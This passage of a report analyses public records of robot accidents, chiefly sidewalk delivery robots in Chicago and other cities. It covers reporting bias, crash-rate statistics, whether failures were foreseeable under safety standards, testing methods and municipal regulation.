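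The best evidence of what happened in an incident is often the robot's own log. An article from the World Economic Forum (2022) compares such a log to an airliner's black box, which can help investigators explain an accident and prevent the next one. But companies keep most logs private, even when they could settle a dispute, as in Tallinn and West Hollywood.

### How selective reporting distorts the mix

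In this invented example, robots in a city cause 1,000 sidewalk obstructions and 10 glass crashes in a year. The press reports 1% of the obstructions and 50% of the crashes. The published ratio is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.01}{10 \times 0.5} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

Obstructions were 100 times as common as glass crashes, but newspapers reported only twice as many of them. As a result, glass crashes make up a third of the published incidents but only 1% of the real ones. They may still deserve a third of an engineer's attention if they are much more dangerous, but the press count can't show whether they are.

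Selective reporting also distorts trends. If a local news site assigns a reporter to robots and the share of obstructions it covers rises from 1% to 3%, the number of published cases triples even if the number of obstructions stays the same. Residents' reports, such as those from Chicago, include some incidents that journalists miss, but they depend on people knowing where to send them.

Comparing two databases can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If one lists 20 incidents, another lists 30, and 10 appear in both, the second has caught half of the first's incidents. If the two found their incidents independently, the second would also have caught about half of all incidents, so the real total would be about

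$$N = \frac{20 \times 30}{10} = 60$$

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would probably give too low a figure. This method requires the two sources to be independent, but both draw heavily on the news, so they are likely to include the same widely covered crashes and miss the same little-reported ones. Comparing news databases also cannot reveal incidents that never had a realistic chance of coverage.

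### What driverless-car companies have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or wheelchair user. For fully automated systems, the same deadline applies when a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

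A company must report an alleged crash once it learns of it, even if the source is a news story or a lawsuit and the company has not verified the allegation. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order named 106 companies in 2026, and NHTSA expected about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving fully automated systems, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

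Mandatory reporting puts crashes on the public record that might never make the news. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a July 2026 report from Miami Beach. By Waymo's account, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into a Waymo robotaxi that had already stopped. The cyclist went to a hospital with serious injuries. The robotaxi apparently did nothing wrong, but Waymo still had to report the crash.

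A raw crash count can be unfair to a company. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to submit their fleet size or the distance their vehicles travel. One company can report more crashes than another simply because it drives more miles or records crashes better. NHTSA declined requests to collect mileage, explaining that the program was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It intends the reports as an early warning of defects.

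NHTSA's crash data leave out near misses and, since 2025, some minor crashes. The agency argues that "fender bender" reports are less likely to help its investigators. AAMVA, an association of motor vehicle administrators, argued in draft comments that patterns of minor failures can be early signs of a systemic defect. NHTSA's argument is reasonable for cars, which produce thousands of reports of more serious crashes a year. AAMVA's is stronger for sidewalk robots, because most of their failures are minor and a high reporting threshold would leave little to study.

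### The gap for sidewalk robots

The federal order covers vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads", so it probably doesn't cover a robot built for sidewalks. A robotaxi company has to tell NHTSA if its vehicle drives into a delivery robot on a public road and damages it, but the delivery robot's operator probably has no duty under the order to report that its robot knocked down a pedestrian.

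States and cities make their own rules. Florida's rules on yielding to pedestrians and Miami Beach's rules on monitoring may prevent accidents, but they don't by themselves produce a public count of injuries.

Local reporting requirements would help, but the data would be hard to combine. One city might count every contact with a pedestrian, while another counts only injuries that need medical treatment. A company operating in both would look more dangerous in the first even if its robots behaved identically. The federal order avoids this problem for cars by using one definition of a crash and one form. American workplace records have gaps, but they at least use national definitions of a fatal injury.

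### What one crash in a million miles can prove

After one of its robots broke the Old Town shelter, Coco said its robots had never hit such a structure before in more than a million miles. This may well be true. If the distance was exactly a million miles, the simplest estimate is one such crash per million miles, but the true rate could be much higher or lower because the estimate is based on a single event.

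If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *λ* per million miles, the probability of exactly *k* crashes in *m* million miles is

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda m)^k e^{-\lambda m}}{k!}$$

Statisticians use the Poisson distribution to model counts of rare events such as crashes. If a fleet has one crash in a million miles, the 95% interval for its crash rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. This interval leaves out rates so low that even one crash would be surprising, and rates so high that it would be surprising to see only one. The top is about 220 times the bottom, so the same record could come from a very safe fleet or a rather poor one.

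A perfect record would also prove less than it seems to. With no crashes in a million miles, the highest rate that the data still allow is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time. Setting

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$$

gives *λm* ≈ 3, or about three crashes per million miles. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million miles, a company would need about 30 million miles without a crash.

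Knightscope's defense after the Stanford collision has the same weakness. The company said its robots had traveled 25,000 miles without a reported incident, but that record would be compatible with up to about 120 reported incidents per million miles, or one every 8,300 miles.

These calculations also assume that the rate stays the same. Robots get new software, move to new cities and encounter new weather, so old miles may be a poor guide to today's risk. If only a tenth of Coco's miles were on streets with glass shelters (an invented figure), the estimated rate on those streets would be ten crashes per million miles. A company that cites its mileage as evidence of safety should publish it by city and software version.

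### Choosing the category after the crash

Another problem with Coco's figure, which more miles would not solve, is that the company chose what to count after the crash. Almost any accident can be described as the first of its kind if the category is defined narrowly enough.

Suppose a fleet can have 20 kinds of accident, and each happens on average once per million miles. The fleet then has an accident about every 50,000 miles, but the company could often truthfully describe an accident as its first of that kind in hundreds of thousands of miles or more. Together, these statements would badly mislead readers about the fleet's overall safety.

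Broadening the category to publicized collisions changes the result. A train had destroyed a Coco robot in Miami two months before the shelter crash. If both collisions fell within the same million miles, the estimate is at least two per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.2. This is still a poor measure of Coco's safety, because journalists also decide after the event what to publicize and may have missed other collisions.

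Companies could reduce selective reporting by deciding in advance which kinds of events to publish. A company could commit to reporting every contact with a person, every collision with property and every stop on a crossing, along with the miles driven. It would then have to count embarrassing events under the same rules as harmless ones.

### Comparing robots with cars, bicycles and couriers

Operators publish their figures in different units. Knightscope now cites 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation, which do not show how far its robots drove. Serve reported 792 active robots a day in the second quarter of 2026, or about 72,000 robot-days, but a robot could drive two miles in a day or twenty. Calculating an injury rate also requires a count of every injury from the same period, which the three incidents in the AI Incident Database don't provide.

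Even complete figures could support opposite conclusions, depending on whether injuries are counted per mile or per hour. Suppose robots traveling at 3 miles per hour injure five people per million miles, and delivery cars averaging 20 miles per hour injure two. Per mile, the robots are two and a half times as dangerous. But the robots cause 15 injuries per million hours and the cars cause 40, so per hour the cars are almost three times as dangerous.

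Injuries per delivery are usually more useful than injuries per mile for deciding whether to replace couriers with robots. A courier in a car may carry several orders on one trip or drive back empty, and a robot may be able to make only the short trips. A fair comparison would match deliveries of similar length in the same neighborhood. It would also count injuries to couriers themselves, where robots have a real advantage because they carry no driver or rider.

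Bicycles are harder to compare because nobody records every mile people cycle, and many falls never reach the police. Couriers who work for themselves may also be missing from employers' injury records. The published figures therefore don't establish whether sidewalk robots injure more or fewer people than cars, bicycles or human couriers. At most, they put rough limits on how common particular kinds of accident are in one company's fleet.

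Deaths are the easiest outcome to compare because few go unrecorded, but they are too rare to be useful here. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million vehicle miles. By the same rule as before, a robot company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million. Serve's fleet of 792 robots would take about a century to cover that distance if each drove an assumed 10 miles a day. Companies and regulators will learn much sooner from minor collisions, falls and blocked paths, but these are the events most likely to go unreported.

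## Which failures could have been foreseen in testing

The public record can't provide reliable accident rates, but it can help show whether engineers could have predicted the failures in it. Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly. After a robot falls into a fountain, it seems obvious that someone should have tested it near steps and water, but before the fall, those steps were one of hundreds of things an engineer might have worried about. Evidence that a failure was foreseeable therefore has to date from before it happened.

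### Four tests

A failure was more foreseeable the more of these tests it meets:

- Standard: a safety standard published before the event named the hazard in its scope or clause headings.
- Research: engineers or scientists had already described the problem.
- Earlier incident: something similar had already happened, to this robot or another machine.
- Short trial: a staged trial of a few days would probably have produced the failure.

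A short trial is likely to find only fairly common failures. If a team stages 100 encounters a day for three days, it has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens on average once in 100 encounters, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that happens once in 10,000, by the same calculation as for the hotel guest's snores.

The trial test always involves some hindsight, because somebody has to judge what an imaginary trial would have produced. To limit this, the trial may include only conditions the company could have expected its robots to meet, such as wheelchair users on a sidewalk.

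### What the standards ask for

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machine safety, and standards for particular machines build on it. The 2010 edition is still current, but ISO is revising it. The draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Designers must also consider bystanders who know little about the machine, "including children", which would cover a toddler who runs into a security robot without using it. They should collect the accident history of similar machines and should not infer a low risk from a short or empty history.

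The draft's list of main changes doesn't include these passages on bystanders and accident history, so the 2010 edition probably contains similar ones. The revision has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the second draft failed a vote and the working group agreed to another round. Comments on a further draft closed on 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

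ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a standard for service robots. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, predates every case. It has separate clauses on battery charging, robot motion, contact with moving parts, people's lack of awareness of robots, and navigation errors. Another clause covers "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", but that heading would fit almost any failure, so it doesn't count as naming a hazard in the grades below.

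ISO wrote this edition for personal care robots, such as mobile servants. In 2021, *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argued that it lacked requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders and treated public spaces as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices. A second edition has reached the approval stage, according to ISO's *Robotics*. An earlier draft of that edition, in ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also covers professional service robots but sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic. A robot could therefore satisfy that draft even if no one had checked whether it can read a pedestrian signal.

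ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no component has broken. It describes how a "triggering condition" can expose a "functional insufficiency" and lead the vehicle to behave dangerously. In the Chicago crashes, the clear pane would be the triggering condition, and the sensors' inability to detect it would be the insufficiency. If the standard applied to sidewalk robots, Coco's statement that its crash "was not a sensor malfunction" would be no defense.

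UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL issued the first version in August 2020, after the K5, Pittsburgh and hotel cases (UL, 2020). The 2024 edition covers commercial robots that run without skilled supervision, indoors or outdoors (UL, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots*, 2025). Robots must pose no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse (UL Standards & Engagement, *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*).

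Fixed arms such as the one in Goseong fall under a different standard, ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) replaced the 2011 edition, which was current when the technician died.

### Grading the cases

In the table, "unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question. "No" never appears in the column for earlier incidents, because nobody can show that a similar incident had never happened anywhere.

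| Case | Standard | Research | Earlier incident | Short trial | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K5 and toddler, 2016 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | ISO 13482 covered collisions. A child-sized dummy moving erratically would have tested both sides' accounts. |
| K5 in fountain, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Navigation errors had their own clause, and wheel slip was a textbook problem. A test yard can include loose brick. |
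| Hotel voice assistant, by 2019 | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Safety standards concern injury more than lost sleep. Speech engineers knew about false triggers, and a few snoring testers would have caused them. |
| Ocado fire, Andover, 2019 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | ISO 13482 named battery charging, but a rare charger fault would probably not appear within days. |
| Curb ramp, Pittsburgh, 2019 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No clause heading covered blocked ramps. A wheelchair user crossing toward the robot would have exposed the problem. |
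| Ocado fire, Erith, 2021 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Stored energy was a named hazard, and Andover had already burned. Ocado has not explained why the robots collided. |
| Reversing robot, Arizona, 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Collisions were a named hazard, but Starship has not explained why the robot reversed. |
| Robot arm, Goseong, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An Australian regulator had described nearly the same death in 2013. One box held at the sensor could have started the arm. |
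| Warehouse grid, Ravenhall, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Workers had died inside the reach of running robots before. If the regulator is right, opening the entrance would have shown that the robots kept moving. |
| Mobility scooter, West Hollywood, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Collisions and abrupt stops were known problems, and the Pittsburgh case was six years old. Scooter riders could have tested the robot. |
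| Humanoid kick, Xiangyang, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Contact with moving parts had its own clause. A robot performing the same kick would have hit a dummy within reach. |
| Train collision, Miami, 2026 | No | Unknown | Yes | No | Trains had long hit vehicles stalled on crossings, but the breakdown was too rare for a short trial. |
| Serve robot and glass, Chicago, 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Researchers had warned about glass for years. A team could have driven the robot toward clean panes at several angles. |
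| Coco robot and glass, Chicago, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Serve's crash came two days earlier. It is unclear how often operators would have made the same choice. |
| Red light, Tallinn, 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Night glare was a known problem for cameras. Starship has not said how often its robots read this signal correctly. |

All fifteen cases meet at least one test, partly because one test is easy to meet, and ten meet two or more. The trial column is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having read the right document. By that test, a few days of work would probably have exposed nine of the failures.

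The research column relies partly on what specialists already knew. For example, Liang and colleagues describe abrupt stops that startle passersby as a problem experienced researchers already know. A more public source could also have prompted testing for the West Hollywood failure. Six months before the collision, UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) linked the standard to disabled people's encounters with robots.

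### Known hazards, new combinations and surprises

Eleven of the fifteen cases involved a known hazard in a fairly ordinary form, such as a child near a heavy robot, a clean pane of glass or a technician within reach of a robot arm.

In three other cases, known hazards combined in a way that separate tests would probably have missed. The Tallinn robot faced darkness, a lit advertisement and aligned signals at once. In West Hollywood, one protective function steered the robot into Mark Chaney's path and another stopped it there. At Erith, by Ocado's account, a collision between robots led to a fire, whereas the Andover fire had started at a charger. ISO 21448 calls one version of this problem a "multiple-point functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness that causes danger only together with weaknesses in other components.

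None of the cases clearly involved a hazard that nobody had described and that no sensible list of tests would have included. The Arizona case can't be classified yet because the cause of the reversal is unknown.

Surprises may be more common among failures in general than among these cases, because an incident needs an explanation to qualify as a case, and the strangest failures may be the hardest to explain. Even if the other fourteen cases were a random sample, they could include no surprises when almost a fifth of all failures were surprises.

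### The argument that surprises never stop

Vijay Kumar, who commented on the Chicago crashes, is much less confident that failures can be predicted. In the article posted by GRASP Lab, he said there are "millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong" and that an unstructured environment makes them very hard to predict. Guidance on automated driving gives this view some support. According to the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, brainstorming, checklists and field studies have not proved particularly effective at finding hazards, mainly because driving involves so many different situations.

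Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers of self-driving cars often drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. He says this works if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble, but works badly if the trouble comes from a vast number of kinds, each very rare.

Let *λ<sub>i</sub>* be how often surprise *i* occurs per mile. If developers fix every kind they encounter, the expected rate of surprises after *M* miles of testing is

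$$R(M) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i M}$$

Suppose a hypothetical robot initially meets a surprise once every 100 miles on average. There are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring about once in 1,000 miles. After 10,000 miles of testing, its developers have almost certainly found all ten, and the expected rate of surprises they have not seen before is below one in two million miles.

The second robot has 100,000 kinds of failure, each occurring on average once in 10 million miles. After a million miles, its developers have fixed about 9,500 of them, but the failure rate has fallen by less than 10%.

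The mathematics is right, and real streets probably contain both sorts of surprise. But Koopman's argument is about what remains after developers have dealt with the common hazards. If robots still fail around hazards as common as a clean bus shelter or a wheelchair at a curb ramp, their developers have not yet reached that stage.

Kumar might answer that a known hazard is only one of thousands, and that nobody can test for them all. This is a good objection to the standard and research tests, because a large enough literature describes nearly every hazard.

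It is less convincing for the seven sidewalk cases, because six tests would cover them:

- a pedestrian passing close behind the robot
- a wheelchair user heading for the ramp where it waits
- a scooter rider overtaking it
- a clear pane
- a signal after dark
- a breakdown on a crossing

The situations on this list are everyday features of city streets. Although the list is easy to write in hindsight, a team would plausibly have included them in the first hundred situations it wrote down. At half a day each, a hundred tests would take ten working weeks.

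### What each kind of testing can find

Simulation is best for faults that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. In the simulator built by Nguyen and colleagues, an engineer can lock a joint, delay a control signal, let a sensor drift or cut the power at any moment. The software then records what the robot touches and how hard. A delivery company could use the same method to stop a virtual robot at every meter of a route, including on the railway track, and learn where a breakdown is dangerous.

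But a simulator contains only the effects someone has programmed into it. If its lidar beams stop at every surface, a virtual robot will detect every pane of glass, and even ten million simulated miles will produce no shelter crash. Kumar describes edge cases as things that simulators haven't yet modeled, so running the same simulator for longer won't reveal them.

Staged trials use real glass, real light and the robot's own sensors. They can also cover many combinations of conditions with few set-ups. Suppose a team lists ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as darkness, rain, a lit advertisement and signals that line up. Testing every combination would take 1,024 set-ups, but 12 carefully chosen ones are enough to include every combination of presence and absence for any three conditions.

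Engineers call this combinatorial testing, and the bibliography of ISO 21448 includes a report on it. If Starship's explanation is complete, the Tallinn failure needed three conditions, and those 12 set-ups would have included that combination. The method still depends on someone listing all three. A team would also need to repeat each set-up, because a robot may fail only some of the time.

Staged trials can test people as well. A charger is unlikely to fail during a three-day trial, but a fire drill at Andover might have shown whether staff knew when to call the fire service and knew to leave the sprinklers on. A company could also disable a robot in a safe yard, tell its operators that it has stopped on a railway crossing, and time how long they take to contact the railway.

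A limited pilot exposes a robot to local habits and places that the engineers didn't think of. Liang and colleagues recommend visiting the site and testing repeatedly there and in the laboratory, with enough time left to make changes. They found that the root cause of a failure was often how the team had prepared.

A pilot can also give false reassurance. If a handler walks beside each robot, as Starship's handlers did in Pittsburgh, people may ask the handler to move it, and the company may never learn that the robot would not have moved on its own. A pilot that runs from May to August does not test the robots on winter evenings. Members of the public also take part without agreeing to, so a pilot is a poor way to discover something that a test with a dummy could have shown.

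A software update that fixes one behavior can break another. Making a robot less hesitant in crowds, for example, might also make it reverse more often. Engineers usually guard against this with regression testing, in which they rerun the old tests on each new version. A technical report on automated driving, ISO (2020), covers regression prevention and monitoring after release.

Companies can also send an update to a few robots first. Suppose a new fault appears once in 2,000 robot-days. In a fleet of 800, it would appear every two and a half days on average, but a week's trial on 40 robots would have only a 13% chance of revealing it. A gradual release can therefore catch frequent faults early, but finding rarer ones requires tests designed to provoke them.

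Safety fixes need testing too. Under the draft of ISO 12100, designers have to check whether a protective measure creates new hazards. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, for example, so they may spend longer among the people waiting there.

### Why a company may know of a hazard and still launch

The public evidence doesn't show which of these companies, if any, knew beforehand about the weakness that led to its failure. Knowing about a hazard would not always have stopped a launch, and it isn't always a good enough reason to stop one.

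No machine is free of risk. ISO's draft allows a "tolerable risk", which depends on the context and on society's current values. In practice, this leaves much of the judgment to the company that wants to sell the machine. Europe's trade union confederation has objected that EU machinery law doesn't recognize the term, according to CEN-CENELEC.

Cost can make that judgment worse. In an invented example, better glass detection costs $300 per robot, or $600,000 for a fleet of 2,000, and prevents four shelter crashes a year at $10,000 each. Over three years the company would save $120,000, so it would lose money on the fix.

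Now suppose that one crash in 100 seriously injures somebody, at a cost of $5 million. That adds an average of $50,000 per crash, and the total savings rise to $720,000. The fix is then worth making to the company only if it expects to pay for the injuries. If it expects the injured person to bear the cost, or assumes that nobody will get hurt because nobody has been so far, it has a financial reason to launch without the fix.

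A year of extra testing could cause more injuries than it prevents if robots replace car trips and injure fewer people than cars do. Serve's Ali Kashani said that every robot delivery is "one less trip a car has to make", but some replace a courier on a bicycle or a customer's walk, and there is no good public comparison of the injury rates. Even if robots are safer than cars overall, that would be a poor reason to skip a short test, since a few days of driving robots toward glass or past wheelchair users would barely delay a launch.

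## How operators, cities and the public responded

Cost also affects how a company responds to a failure. An apology costs little, a new software rule costs somewhat more, and new sensors for 2,000 robots cost a lot. Most operators combined several of these responses.

| Response | Examples | Can it prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Knightscope on the fountain, Starship on the red light in Tallinn | Only if somebody acts on it |
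| Apology | Starship in Pittsburgh, Serve in Chicago | No |
| Compensation | The settlement in Xiangyang, new glass in Chicago | Indirectly, by making failures expensive |
| Local patch | Starship's detour in Tallinn, Coco's rule against driving through shelters | Yes, at the places it covers |
| Redesign | Ocado's removal of the plastic lid | Yes, if it addresses the cause |
| Withdrawal | The hotel's robots, the K5 in Dublin, Ohio | Yes, but the service ends too |

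There is little evidence on how well the fixes worked. Ocado's changes after Andover did not prevent the Erith fire, which started differently, though they may have limited the damage. Starship corrected its map in Pittsburgh in 2019, but that could not prevent problems with other companies' robots. In 2026 a councilmember in Glendale, California, described a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*.

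The Chicago bus shelters allow a rough estimate. Serve had joined Coco in the city about six months before their robots broke two shelters, so the rate over that shared period was one every three months. No third crash of this kind appears to have made the news in the eight months since. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a quiet period would be

$$e^{-8/3} \approx 7\%$$

This is mild evidence that the fixes helped. But a rate based on two crashes could easily be twice the true rate, in which case the chance would be 26%.

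### A joking apology and a disputed injury

A few weeks after the West Town crash, Serve put up an advertisement at the repaired shelter showing the robot and the words "Nasir is sorry." Serve gave the robot a speech bubble admitting that it had taken "'breaking into the market' too literally" and promising to do better, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot apologizes for breaking CTA bus shelter*. Serve also used the advertisement to promote its robots, saying at the bottom that they help reduce traffic and support local businesses.

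Knightscope joked in its robot's voice after the robot fell into a fountain. Knightscope and Serve both responded seriously to the Stanford and West Hollywood collisions, which involved people. Their tone depended more on the outcome than on the danger. An apology in the voice of Serve's robot Nasir blames the robot, although people at Serve chose its sensors and wrote its software. Serve's Ali Kashani took responsibility more directly when he told a reporter, "We made a mistake and we own it."

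Both companies agreed to pay for the shelters, and workers had replaced the glass by the morning after the second crash. Injuries are harder to settle than property damage. According to Government Technology, a 33-year-old man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him.

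### Chicago's pilot program

Chicago Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a two-year trial of delivery robots in July 2022. Gia Biagi, the transportation commissioner, wanted to know whether they could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the city's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). The council approved the program that year, and Coco's first robots arrived in late 2024.

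The city had described the two-year permits as non-renewable. But in 2025 a council committee considered a proposal to renew the permit and let the robots carry other companies' advertisements, as McDevitt reported for The Daily Line. The pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

Serve added 50 robots in September 2025, and the two companies now have about 100 in the city. Josh Robertson, a North Side resident and *Star Wars* fan, was pleased at first that "droids" had arrived. Then, on a walk, he and his family met one with its headlights shining and instinctively got out of its way. He started a petition to pause the program until the city published its safety and accessibility findings, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

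The Chicago petition had more than 800 signatures when CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* appeared. By 8 December 2025 it had over 2,350, and residents had sent in more than 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. The most common complaint was that robots blocked the way, for example by stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, and some people reported collisions.

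The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk. Residents made 350 reports, or about one every 86 miles. Both figures could be accurate, because the permit requires companies to report injuries, while a resident might report any robot that got in the way. Nobody appears to have checked the residents' reports for duplicates or mistakes. But the city had set out to measure obstruction, and a count of injuries would miss most of it.

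In December 2025 the city added a category for robot complaints to 311, its system for non-emergency requests. Coco had been operating for about a year by then, so the city has no comparable count of complaints from the early months.

Daniel La Spata, alderman for the 1st Ward, held an online meeting in February 2026 and then surveyed residents. About 83% of respondents strongly disagreed with expanding the robots' territory, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). He let Coco keep its existing area but refused any expansion in the ward.

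The survey shows strong opposition among respondents, but people with strong feelings are more likely to respond. If a third of residents strongly opposed expansion and were ten times as likely as other residents to respond, the result would also be 83%. In the 34th Ward, where Coco had started, Alderman Bill Conway said he had received only a handful of questions.

After the two shelter crashes, La Spata said that "two in seven days is not great." Mayor Brandon Johnson, Lightfoot's successor, was calmer, saying that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed improvement. He also saw "clearly a need for these forms of deliveries," according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026).

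Johnson's first point is reasonable only if the city collects the pilot's results and acts on them. The city's transportation and business departments have said they are assessing the program's benefits and risks, but they do not appear to have published the findings the petition asked for.

A different kind of failure followed at the end of August, when a woman on a morning run filmed several Coco robots clustered on the sidewalk. Coco apologized and said that a deployment error had caused them to change route at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). If so, one mistake affected several robots at once. A test with a single robot would not reveal this problem, because people can usually walk around one robot but may be unable to pass a group.

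In October, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026). Biometric information usually means data that can identify someone by their face or body. Coco's robots each have five cameras that record constantly, and as with the K5, the concern applies even when the robots work properly.

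The council does not appear to have decided what happens after May 2027. Meanwhile, Serve expanded in December to three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

### Low speed, low weight and fewer car trips

The companies' best argument is that the alternative is often a car. Vignesh Ram of Serve said that a robot carries "1/3,000th the kinetic energy of a car", in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*. The ratio is

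$$\frac{E_r}{E_c} = \frac{m_r}{m_c}\left(\frac{v_r}{v_c}\right)^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, and the subscripts stand for robot and car. A 150-pound robot moving at 3 miles per hour has about 1/2,700 of the energy of a two-ton car at 30, so Ram's figure is fair at walking pace. At 5 miles per hour, the limit the companies gave for Chicago, the ratio is about 1/960. At 11, the top speed of Serve's newest model, it is about 1/200.

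Even at that speed, the robot is much less likely than the car to kill someone it hits. But the argument leaves out people who trip over a robot or fall when a bus brakes for one, which is how several of the documented injuries happened.

The claim about car trips is also partly right. Butcher reported in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* that Serve told Glendale's council its 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025 meant 20,000 fewer car trips. Serve says cars handle about 90% of such deliveries, which reduces the figure to 18,000. If a courier's car carries 1.5 orders per trip (an invented figure), the total falls to 12,000. Vehicles also take the robots to and from a depot in North Hollywood, and two such trips a day would offset about 1,100 of the avoided trips.

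Nearly 11,000 fewer car trips would still benefit a city trying to reduce traffic deaths. *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (City of Culver City, 2026) reports that in Culver City, also in Los Angeles County, the companies made a more modest claim that robots can cut emissions from local deliveries by an average of 16%.

In a survey of 38 Glendale businesses, the 13 restaurants using delivery robots rated them 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. They reported reliable deliveries and pleased customers, but little effect on staffing or the number of orders.

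### Toronto's ban and Los Angeles's expansion

In December 2021, Toronto's city council banned robots from sidewalks and bike lanes until a provincial pilot was in place (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). Restaurants in the city were already using robots from a company called Tiny Mile. The Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee's *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021) had recommended the ban, along with a prohibition on parking or storing the robots on sidewalks.

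Los Angeles allows delivery robots but sets rules on where they may operate and park, and on insurance, accessibility and data reporting. Fisher (2026) reported in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* that Serve grew from two Los Angeles neighborhoods in 2023 to 40 in 2026, with 500 robots.

To protect its sidewalks, Toronto gave up any reduction in car trips that the robots might have brought, while Los Angeles accepted more obstruction in the hope of less traffic. Comparing robot injuries in the two cities would tell us little, because a ban keeps robots from injuring people or blocking wheelchairs. A better comparison would count all delivery injuries, whether caused by robots, cars or bicycles, before and after each decision. Neither city appears to have published such a comparison.

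Most later decisions fall between these two. Restaurant Business reported in spring 2026 that Glendale had approved a moratorium, and Serve said it was moving its robots elsewhere. But according to Fisher, the council had only drafted one. In July the council voted three to two for a citywide pilot instead. City staff had proposed a smaller trial in a limited area, with 25 robots for each of the two operators. A cap per operator only weakly limits crowding, because the total grows with each new company. Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August.

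Elections can also change a city's position. Spacing's *Last Mile Urbanism* (2026) reports that Vancouver's council approved a six-month pilot for that fall. In November, after a new council took office, Maloney's motion *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (2026) proposed cancelling the pilot, citing private use of public space, barriers for disabled people and the effect on local jobs. The result of the vote does not appear to be public yet.

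State law limits what some cities can do. A 2020 Pennsylvania law gives the state's transportation department authority over delivery robots and forbids cities from requiring their own licenses. Philadelphia councilmember Jeffery Young nevertheless proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery, which would effectively end the service and might draw a lawsuit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026). The law does let cities restrict robots that create a safety hazard, and state representative Ben Waxman asked the council to use that power on narrow sidewalks and in the busiest areas.

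### Laughter, help and vandalism

Many people like the robots. One Philadelphian asked whether a robot had a name and then petted it. A regular customer in Glendale told Fisher that the robots "aren't rude" and "don't smoke". Bayard Elfvin, whose camera recorded the West Town crash, felt a little sorry for Nasir.

An experiment by Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, *To Err Is Robot* (2017), suggests one reason. Forty-five people answered a small humanoid's questions and built things from Lego under its direction. The researchers had programmed mistakes into some of the sessions, and people liked the faulty robot better than the flawless one. But the mistakes in this laboratory had no consequences for the participants, and a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot has less reason to like it.

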